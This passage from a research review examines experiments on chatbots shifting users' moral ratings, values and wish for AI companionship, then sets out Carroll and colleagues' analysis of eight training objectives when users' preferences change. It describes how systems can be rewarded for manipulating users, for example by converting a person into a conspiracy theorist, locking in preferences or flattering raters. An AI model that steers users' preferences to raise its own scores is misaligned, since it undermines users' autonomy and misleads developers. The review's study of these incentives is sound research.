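The study's overall measure of persuasion has a similar flaw. It divides each change by the first rating. For the situations the chatbot discussed, it counts any movement in the chatbot's intended direction as positive, which nearly always means movement toward the middle. For the control situations, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. If one rating slips from 7 to 6 and another rises from 3 to 4 in both conditions, without any persuasion, the measure would be 0.24 for the discussed situations and 0.10 for the controls. The reported figures after two weeks were 0.158 and 0.030, so chance drift alone could produce a difference like this one.

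Teng and colleagues addressed the problem in a supplementary analysis that splits the control situations by whether their first rating was above or below 5. This is the right comparison, and it supports an immediate effect. Ratings changed significantly straight after the conversations in both persuasion conditions, but in neither half of the controls. The difference between the persuasion and control situations was significant for strictness (p = 0.008) and narrowly so for leniency (p = 0.045).

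Some doubt remains even here, because the control conversations were about cats and dogs, and people in that group could repeat the rating they remembered. Anyone who spends five minutes discussing the situation itself will probably reconsider their rating, and may give a less extreme one even if nobody argued for it. A neutral conversation about the same situation would have been a better control.

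The case for a lasting effect is much weaker. In the supplementary analysis, the researchers compare ratings given straight after the conversations with those given two weeks later. Control ratings that had started above 5 fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while ratings in the leniency condition stayed about the same. They conclude that the effect of persuasion lasted independently of regression. But the difference between the two groups shrank, so at least part of the leniency that remained after two weeks would have appeared without any persuasion.

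The paper doesn't report the comparison that would settle the matter, which is between the first and last ratings, with the controls split in the same way. The study therefore gives fair evidence that a chatbot can change moral ratings for a few minutes, but leaves open whether any of the change lasts two weeks. It also doesn't support the paper's statement that the effect grew stronger over time, since regression to the mean would produce further drift toward the middle.

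Costello and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning which way the chatbot argued. Both groups began with similar beliefs, so regression to the mean could not have pushed one group up and the other down. Orchinik and Rand, whose chatbot also argued against people's starting views, say that their before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, and rely on comparing people who saw a warning with people who didn't.

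Even a lasting change in these ratings would not show that anyone's values had changed. The researchers chose situations that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral, with only middling confidence. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and after two weeks the overall measure of change in the punishment ratings did not differ significantly between the persuasion and control conditions. Someone who has come to care less about fairness in general would probably also want a milder punishment for the manager, while someone who has merely thought of an excuse for him might lower only one of the two ratings.

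## Ordinary chatbot use with no instruction to persuade

Most deployed assistants are not instructed to take a side, but people still ask them contested questions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the UK and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. It also found that chatbots taught people about as much as searching the web did. Some of the change from ordinary use is therefore learning, which can bring people's beliefs closer to a chatbot's answers because the answers are right.

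### Opinions after a conversation with no assigned side

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot also moves opinions on a question that facts alone can't settle. Its 616 UK participants rated feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In two groups the model was instructed to hold one of the two positions, and in a third it had no assigned stance. A control group recorded their own views without AI, so the comparison accounts for the effect of thinking the question over.

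The version with no assigned stance moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", compared with the control group. That is about two-fifths of the average effect in the large UK study of chatbots told to persuade, although the topics differed and the UK conversations were in writing. Nearly all the conversations contained flattery, which affected how people experienced them but was not linked to how far their opinions moved. Good ratings would therefore not have shown which conversations were influential.

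Even reading a chatbot's summaries can slightly shift people's opinions. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people who read a chatbot's default summaries of history gave opinions averaging 3.57, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia. Higher numbers are more liberal.

### Values before and after one conversation

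An opinion on feminism is an attitude toward one thing. Rahman and colleagues looked for changes in values, using a standard questionnaire, the PVQ-RR. It consists of 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The answers fall into four groups of values: openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as tradition and security) and self-transcendence (concern for others). The first two make up "personal focus" and the other two "social focus". The main score is the difference between them, weighted by the number of questions:

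personal focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2.

A score of 0 means that a person gives both sides equal weight.

The 200 participants, all US adults, completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice for the poster, and answered a different third of the questionnaire. In one dilemma, the poster had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying with a partner who liked their current city.

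The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed each model to act as a thinking partner, without recommending a decision or arguing for any value. The other 50 people read a fixed text that the researchers made by merging the three models' summaries of the dilemma. This control group also saw AI-written text under the same "AI assistant" label, but could not reply to it.

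Relative to the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points among people who used ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. All the groups started on the social side of the scale, and the three that talked to a chatbot moved to the personal side. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Ratings for self-transcendence hardly fell, so people did not report caring much less about others.

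In the third round, when nobody had an AI, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant. The effect faded slightly less than these differences suggest, because roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group. Its scores rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds, while the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27.

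The control group read an AI's text, so the experiment measures only the added effect of having a conversation and would miss any influence that reading and chatting share. The people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second round, so some of the shift may come from extra time with the dilemma.

Participants' average scores moved, but the participants did not detectably converge. Two people with scores of −1 and 0 who both gain 0.4 are still a full point apart. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's profile of four values lay from the average profile of the others in their group. They found no sign that people were coming to rank the values in the same order, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate change. By the third round, people in the chatbot groups did differ less in how strongly they favoured some values over others. Their written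 advice did not become more alike, and each person's advice resembled their own conversation more than someone else's conversation about the same dilemma.

A measure of disagreement within a population, such as the misalignment score for agents with conflicting goals, could therefore miss a shift like this one. Users' ratings of the chatbots would also have missed it, because those ratings did not predict whose values moved.

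### Choosing between an AI and a person

Using a chatbot can also change how much people want to use it again. Shi, Fang and colleagues studied this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports two short experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner, and the two exchanged messages for five minutes. AI and human partners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

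Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger the next time they had such an experience, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The paper concludes that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose it again. Its own counts of people's first choices suggest a different emphasis:

| Partner in the conversation | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time |
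|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Most of the difference seems to come from people who turned away from AI after talking to a stranger. They had found strangers much less judgmental than they expected. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable, and the experiments had no group that talked to nobody. They clearly show that the choice of partner affects what people want next, but they don't show that talking to an AI for five minutes makes people want to do it more.

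The conversations with AI changed people's beliefs about it, raising their ratings of the emotional support it could give by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. What they want from a listener may still be the same.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also report a longer trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Chance decided whether they received daily prompts on personal topics, received prompts on non-personal topics, or talked about whatever they liked. It also decided whether they typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an expressive one. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human:

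| Conversations | Chose a chatbot, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The trial had no group without a chatbot, but the non-personal group can serve as a comparison. The share choosing a chatbot rose by 12.8 percentage points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. In the open-ended group, which is closest to everyday use, it rose by 10.7 points more than in the non-personal group, although only about a tenth of the open-ended conversations dealt with emotional support. The fall in the share choosing a human did not differ significantly between the open-ended and non-personal groups.

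Dropout may have biased the comparison in the table. Before the conversations began, people in the personal group were already more likely to choose a chatbot than people in the non-personal group (31.6% versus 20.2%). With around 330 people in each group, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis includes only those who kept up the daily conversations and completed the surveys. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences, but no adjustment can show how the preferences of the people who left would have changed.

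*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Because people chose how long to talk, loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as resulted from it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain this, since the trial had no group that used no chatbot. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they have no baseline from before that week.

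In a larger trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people talk to it only once. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The typical model released in 2025 falls slightly on the warm side of this range.

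After a month, people who used the warmer versions scored 5.8 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, on interest in seeking AI companionship in future than people who used the colder ones. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised this interest by 7.5 points. Neither difference was statistically significant a month after a single conversation. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

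### What a preference for the system does to its scores

People in these trials came to want the chatbot itself more, but their opinions did not move toward the chatbot's. Wanting the chatbot more can still raise scores based on agreement, such as users' approval.

In the short experiments, people who talked to an AI were more satisfied if they had asked for one than if they had asked for a person. The paper's comparisons imply a difference of about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The AI's messages were equally empathetic in both groups, according to the researchers' coding with a language model. If the share of people who prefer AI rose by 11.6 percentage points, as it did in the personal group, the average rating would rise by about 0.09 points without any improvement in the chatbot. This assumes that people who came to prefer AI would rate it as highly as those who preferred it from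 the start. It probably overstates the effect, since people who prefer AI from the start may differ in other ways.

Usage would rise more directly, because people who want to discuss personal matters with a chatbot will open it more often. A developer who trains on users' approval, or on whether they return the next day, would then reward this change in preference along with any real improvement to the chatbot.

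Satisfaction and usage don't always rise together. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants became sadder about each week's conversations ending, especially in the final week. About 23% came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. A developer who relied on usage might think the product was succeeding even as ratings showed it losing its appeal. Developers often train on ratings of single first conversations, which would favour the warmer versions most strongly.

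### Where the system itself stands

To show that people moved toward a system's opinions or values, a study has to place the system on the same scale as the people. Few studies of ordinary use do this:

| Study | What changed in people | Evidence of the system's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Priorities among values | Earlier audits of other models |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Opinion on feminism | The shift itself, and earlier audits |
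| Agarwal and colleagues | Style and content of writing | American writers, as a stand-in |
| Shi and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues | Wish to talk to an AI | None needed, as the preference is for the system itself |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the three chatbots drew people toward the individualist values that earlier audits have found in commercial models. This is plausible, but they did not give those chatbots the questionnaire. They cite research in which other models filled it in, so doing this would take little work. Participants began with personal focus scores of around −0.4. The shift moved them toward the chatbots if the chatbots scored 0.5, but further away if the chatbots scored −0.8. Frantzi and colleagues' reasoning is partly circular, because they treat the movement of opinion as a sign of the model's leaning.

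Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the US write about subjects such as their favourite food, some of them with sentence completions suggested by GPT-4o. Indians who received these suggestions wrote more like Americans. In an illustration in the paper, a user means to name the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan as a favourite celebrity but accepts the suggestion of Sylvester Stallone. The written answer has moved toward the model's, but the user's real favourite may not have changed.

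Some experiments record both the person and the AI, as the debate study by Jiang and colleagues did. Rahman and colleagues cite one experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions alone. In another, people's descriptions of their own personality moved toward a chatbot's traits. None of these experiments followed people's values or political opinions through months of everyday use.

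### A trial that could settle the question

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment on political attitudes. It argues that nobody has adequately tested the effects of real-world use over a politically meaningful period. The experiment could also show whether people's views move toward those of the assistant they use, but only if it included two assistants with different positions.

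The experiment would need three randomly assigned groups. One would use assistant A and another would use assistant B, which would be about equally capable and friendly but give different default answers to some of the survey's questions. Neither assistant would be instructed to persuade. The third group would receive no assistant and carry on as usual, as 60 people did in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). A neutral chatbot would be a poor control because the comparison would leave out any influence that chatbot had. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a neutral chatbot as a control, which suited its purpose of showing that chatbots with value-laden framing changed people's choices about US defence spending.

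Suppose that on one question, with answers from 0 to 10, assistant A stands at 8 and assistant B at 3. The trial might produce these averages:

| Group | Before | After six months | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5.0 | 5.2 | – |
| Assistant A (at 8) | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.4 |
| Assistant B (at 3) | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.3 |

Here each assistant has moved people toward its own position. If both groups had ended at 5.6, chatbot use would have changed people's opinions, but not toward each system's own view.

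In the same figures, if assistant A has not changed, its gap with its own users is 2.4, compared with 2.8 for people who had no assistant. Its score is therefore better by 0.4 because it moved its users' preferences toward its own. To show whether anything rewarded that improvement, the company would have to disclose what it trains on and how it chooses which version to release.

The proposed trial should survey people twice, a few weeks apart, before anyone receives an assistant. This would provide a baseline and show how much people's answers vary on their own. It is difficult to find people who haven't already used chatbots. In the OpenAI trial, 47% of participants already typed messages to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. The proposed trial would have to recruit people who seldom use chatbots, so its results might not apply to heavy users. Once participants have assistants, monthly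 surveys would show whether small shifts in their answers accumulate, and a final survey a month after the assistants are withdrawn would show whether those shifts last. The surveys should ask about facts as well as values and policies, to help separate people who want something different from people who have learned something.

Researchers would have to survey the assistants too. They would ask a fixed copy of the model each question many times, in different wordings, and then ask again inside participants' own accounts, where memory may have made the assistant echo its user. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), some participants saw their own values next to those attributed to an AI, so it is practical to place both on one scale. Participants in this trial should not see the comparison, since it might change how much they rely on the assistant.

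The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of *d* standard deviations, when answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, each group needs about

15.7 × (1 − r²) / d² people.

For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.7, the researchers would need 800 people in each group. If only 39% of participants stayed in the analysis, as in the OpenAI trial, they would need to enrol about 2,100 people per group, or more than 6,000 in all. They would also need to keep surveying people who stopped using their assistant, who may be the ones it influenced least.

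## Eight objectives for people whose preferences change

Even if a trial showed exactly how much an assistant changes its users' preferences, its developers would still have to choose an objective to train it on. Scoring the assistant by users' current preferences can reward it for influencing them, while scoring it by their initial preferences penalizes it for changes they welcome. In the 2024 paper that describes Alice and her healthy-eating assistant, Carroll and colleagues compare these two objectives with six others. They conclude that each of the eight either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

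### A reward function that the system can change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system acts, and the action affects the next state. A reward function, which stays the same throughout, gives each step a number. The goal of training is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

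In the 2024 paper's version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function can change. The person's cognitive state, written θ, covers everything that affects how they would rate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the outside world.

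R(θ, t) is the reward that the person would give to step *t* if they were in cognitive state θ, even if they are in a different state at that step. A sober man can say what he wants his friends to do when he is drunk, but he may give a different answer once he is drunk. The model includes both answers, so a developer has to choose which one counts.

Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if it makes their cognitive state develop differently than it would under an inaction policy, where the system always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. This definition is broader than those based on causal diagrams because it includes side effects that don't affect the score, such as those that remained in Farquhar and colleagues' news simulation.

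### The same numbers for a conspiracy theorist and a personal trainer

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him keep his original outlook or return to it. His rewards per step are:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
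| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the outlook Bob has when it acts. The first push scores -100, and every later one scores 100. Influence therefore totals 0 after two steps and 100 after three, while doing nothing totals 20 and then 30. From the third step on, influence has the higher total.

Even a large initial loss of reward can be recovered over enough steps. If the first push lost 1,000, influence would still give more total reward from the 13th step on, because the converted Bob gives 100 per step and the original Bob only 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two cognitive states, where the person can't return from the second to the first. If the person can give a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough.

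No policy is best from both the original Bob's point of view and the converted Bob's. Over three steps, constant conspiracy theories are worth −300 to the original Bob and 300 to the converted one. The paper calls such cases normatively ambiguous. Most people would probably side with the original Bob, but the numbers give no reason to favor him.

A second story has the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. After exercising, she rates nudges 100, even for times when she is tired. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, but many people who would protect Bob from the system would like the trainer to nudge Diana, although others would call that paternalistic.

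### The eight formulas

In the table, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θₜ is their state at step *t*, and θₙ is their state at the end. Σ means the sum over all steps, and the system maximises the expected value.

| Objective | Formula | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t) | The person living through each moment should judge it |
| Final | Σ R(θₙ, t) | People often judge best in hindsight |
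| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, t) | If later preferences don't count, the system seems to have no reason to change them |
| Natural-shift | Σ R(θ, t), averaged over the states the person might be in at step *t* under inaction | People change without AI, so the standard should change too |
| Constrained | Σ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the person's development as it is under inaction | This rules out influence directly |
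| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the next step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit changes in it |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ*, t), for one chosen state θ* | One cognitive state is the right judge |
| ParetoUD | Σ R(θ, t) must be at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ | No version of the person should lose |

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. The next table lists the best policy under each objective for three of the paper's examples. In the first, Bob starts with his original outlook. In the second, Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. In the third, a feed can show news or clickbait.

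| Objective | Bob | Derek | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
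| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the only objectives that avoid, in all three examples, an outcome the researchers consider undesirable. They do so each time by choosing inaction, which for the feed means showing news.

### Which training methods resemble which objective

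Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment and the system adds up the clicks. A chatbot trained to maximise the total of the ratings a user gives after every reply in a conversation would also come close to this objective.

The final objective allows even more influence. Bob's system can convert him in a single step, which he then rates at 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an annotator reads a whole answer before judging it. By then the answer may have flattered the annotator, sounded more authoritative than it should or left something out. This comparison treats each word or word fragment the model writes as a step. If a whole answer is one step, the same training method looks myopic, since it counts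 only that answer's rating. Most recommenders in use are also myopic, at least formally.

Developers use something like the initial objective when they first learn what someone wants and then train a system to satisfy those wants over long conversations, as with Charlie's therapy chatbot. Inferring a person's goals from demonstrations can work the same way. Farquhar and colleagues' method and the penalty for recommenders that shift preferences both fit the natural-shift objective. Attempts to correct human feedback for cognitive biases resemble the privileged objective. The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the paper's own proposals.

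These matches are approximate because they assume that a system's data reveal the person's cognitive state, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers enough of the possible cases. In practice, a reward model usually blends the judgments of many people at different times. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to a privileged objective whose θ* nobody chose. Using paid annotators also complicates the comparison, because training rewards influence over the annotators, who may never use the product.

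### Why freezing initial preferences is no cure

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob only if he starts with his original outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the system would push him back, against his new wishes. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because if the system has kept his outlook the same, he will ask for the same things again.

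Optimising the initial objective can also change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. His initial preferences still favour poetry, so the best policy under this objective is to make him a poet and keep him one. His later dissatisfaction could be arbitrarily large without affecting the initial score.

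The natural-shift objective leads to the same advice, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition. The best policy under the final objective, however, lets him stop at the last step, presumably because his ambition then returns and he looks back with approval on his time as a poet.

Readers may disagree about whether Derek's assistant does anything wrong. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him less happy, and some people would say that a good friend should help him. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as undesirable but accept that this is a moral judgment. Either way, the example shows that a system can have an incentive to change preferences even when its score ignores the changes.

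### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

A system that looks only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob. Clickbait has the opposite pattern, with an immediate reward and later damage. Suppose a trusting reader rates a news story 1 and clickbait 2, but after seeing clickbait she becomes disillusioned and rates everything 0. A myopic feed shows her clickbait immediately and scores a total of 2 over ten steps. A feed that plans for all ten steps shows nine news stories before the clickbait and scores 11.

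Using the trusting reader's initial preferences doesn't protect her either. She initially values clickbait at 2 at every step, so ten pieces score 20 by those preferences, although she would actually get only 2 from them.

A longer horizon can have three effects. It lets a system discover influence that takes many steps, gives the system time to make up for an initial loss, and includes later harm in its score. The first two favour influence, and the third can discourage it. All three can act on the same kind of influence, as in an example in the paper's appendix. Without influence, the person gives a score of 1 at each step. With it, the first two steps score −10 each, and the following ones score 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

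A real system can influence people in several ways at once. YouTube tried optimizing over longer horizons, partly to discourage clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to addict its users, so there may be no single horizon that removes both problems.

A system's horizon can also be longer than it seems. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose each one to maximise the time a user would spend watching in the whole session, so each choice depended on what the user and the recommender would probably do next. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the sessions it produces, and the system's predictions are accurate enough, its policy will approach the one that long-horizon training would have found. Unlike the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues studied,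 this effect doesn't require copying the most successful systems.

### Objectives that avoid influence, choose a judge or require agreement

Since neither a fixed baseline nor a short horizon is enough, a developer could use the constrained objective, which forbids influence outright. But this also rules out influence that people would welcome. Diana's trainer could never nudge her, and a French tutor would break the rule if lessons made a student fonder of French films. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

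The privileged objective lets a developer choose the original Bob and the energetic Diana as judges. A more ambitious version would use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster, an idea the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody can put people in that condition and ask them, and inferring those preferences from ordinary feedback would require an accurate model of human error. Even with the right judge, the system could still influence people's preferences. If Derek's ambition is the privileged view, the system still makes him a poet who has lost that ambition.

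ParetoUD instead requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could improve it for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's original version rates every policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories below inaction, so inaction is the only choice.

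In one example, ParetoUD does act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade them to do either. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either career, while the cook and the teacher would each prefer their own. All three versions of Taylor think staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to persuade Taylor either way. But it doesn't choose between the careers, and the researchers leave that choice to an arbitrary tie-break. All three versions agree that the assistant should help, but this doesn't mean they agree to let it pick the career.

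ParetoUD also doesn't always prevent people from ending up less satisfied. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, which gives him a reward of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, so that he drinks two. His original self rates this outcome at 0, up from −1, but his new, anxious self rates it at −5. ParetoUD accepts this policy because both selves prefer drinking two units to drinking one. It doesn't compare his new rating of −5 with the −1 he would have given without the assistant. The researchers consider this result hard to assess.

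The requirement for agreement also becomes harder to meet as systems become more capable. Every reachable version of the person has a veto, even a version that only months of manipulation could produce. A system that can change people in more ways therefore has more versions to satisfy, even if it never creates them.

### How far the conclusion depends on the model

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail or rule out a better objective. Carroll and colleagues mention two other candidates: minimising the worst regret of any version of the person, and combining the versions' preferences with standard rules for collective decisions. They expect the first to have similar problems, and their preliminary work on the second was not encouraging. Their model assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person.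 Real systems would have to learn both, so the problem is likely to be harder in practice.

Bob's case is less clearly about preferences than Derek's. If Bob wants conspiracy theories because he has come to believe false ones, a developer could favor his original outlook because it was better informed. Instructing a chatbot to use only accurate arguments, which helped in the persuasion experiments, would address part of the problem. The researchers agree that a change in belief should generally not count as a change in reward, but note that current methods for learning rewards don't separate the two. Accurate information would not settle Derek's case, because he already accepts that poetry may not make him happy.

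Another weak point is adding up numbers from different versions of a person. The paper's appendix gives this example:

| Person's outlook | System does nothing | System influences them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Changed | 25 | 20 |

Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. But the real-time objective favours influence at every step except the last, because the changed person gives higher numbers to everything. Over three steps this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for inaction. If the numbers measure happiness on a common scale, the change may be a good thing. If they are ratings, the system may only have made the person a more generous rater. A company that trains on approval would reward the system in both cases.

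A defender of the real-time objective might answer that Bob's numbers must be wrong, because if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should penalize the first push enough to outweigh all the later rewards. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers to outweigh the penalty, and the original Bob could respond again, without end. Each version would be voting strategically instead of reporting how much the outcome matters to him.

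The cautious objectives, which are meant to protect people from influence, avoid some of these comparisons but depend heavily on what counts as doing nothing. For the feed, the researchers treat showing news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait had been the default, the constrained objective would require the feed to keep producing disillusioned readers, because that is how readers would develop under inaction. ParetoUD would also keep the clickbait, since the trusting reader prefers it and would veto a switch to news.

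It also matters when inaction begins. Doing nothing from today may come too late to undo earlier influence, as with the people who switched off X's algorithm.

### Past, present and future selves

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed these problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book from which Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story. Parfit doubted that people could judge their lives as a whole, from no particular point in time, because people make every judgment at some particular moment. He also discussed a theory that it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. This theory is close to the initial objective, especially if the system keeps updating its plan to fit the person's present aims.

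The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption. He suggests that someone facing such a choice should think of themselves as a group of selves with different values. In his book on the subject, he proposes basing the decision on a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves.

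Applied to Bob, this makes the difficulty precise. Give his present self a weight of *w* and his future self the rest. If the system converts him, the present Bob gives each conspiracy theory −100 and the future Bob gives it 100. If it leaves him alone, both give 10. The weighted average favours conversion if

−100w + 100(1 − w) > 10,

which means that *w* is less than 0.45. A weight of 0.6 on the present self would protect Bob, but because Diana's numbers are the same, it would also leave her on the couch. To treat them differently, someone has to choose different weights, perhaps according to how each future self would come about.

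Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's account as significant progress but doubt that it settles how to choose the weights. If a person revises the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. Pettigrew was also writing about people choosing for themselves. An AI system that follows the same rule could create a person's future self and then count that self's values.

Pettigrew's work on nudges deals with influence from outside. A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that this test can give the wrong answer when the nudge changes the values that people use to judge it. A blog post with the same title points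 out that even subliminal messages or emotional blackmail could pass this test if people approved afterwards. It describes asking people both before and after as a natural response.

The paper's examples show why asking a person only before or only after a change is not enough. Bob would approve of his conversion afterwards but not before, and Derek would approve of becoming a poet before but not afterwards. Requiring approval at both times rules out both changes. ParetoUD extends this test to policies with many steps and to every version of the person that the system could bring about. Measuring an agreement score only at the end corresponds to asking afterwards, and measuring it against the person's starting preferences corresponds to asking before.

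### Replies and extensions since 2025

Later papers cite the warning that training an AI system as if people's preferences were fixed can reward manipulation. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives it as one reason an AI system's ability to understand other minds could be dangerous as well as useful.

*Moral Change or Noise?* bases the choice between earlier and later answers on why they changed, information that the numbers for Bob and Diana leave out. If people are still forming a view, the paper suggests that developers keep asking them. This advice is harder to apply when the system collecting the answers has also taken part in their thinking.

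*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses Pettigrew's idea to criticise assistants that hold people to their past preferences. An assistant that learns only from a user's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. The paper also draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform a person's values in ways that are hard to foresee. An assistant that anchors people to their present values might keep them from such experiences. The paper's main remedy is faster updating, which moves the assistant toward the real-time objective. This does no harm in the paper's model, because the assistant only follows its user and doesn't plan. But a system trained to maximise users' current satisfaction over many steps would have the same incentive as the one that converts Bob.

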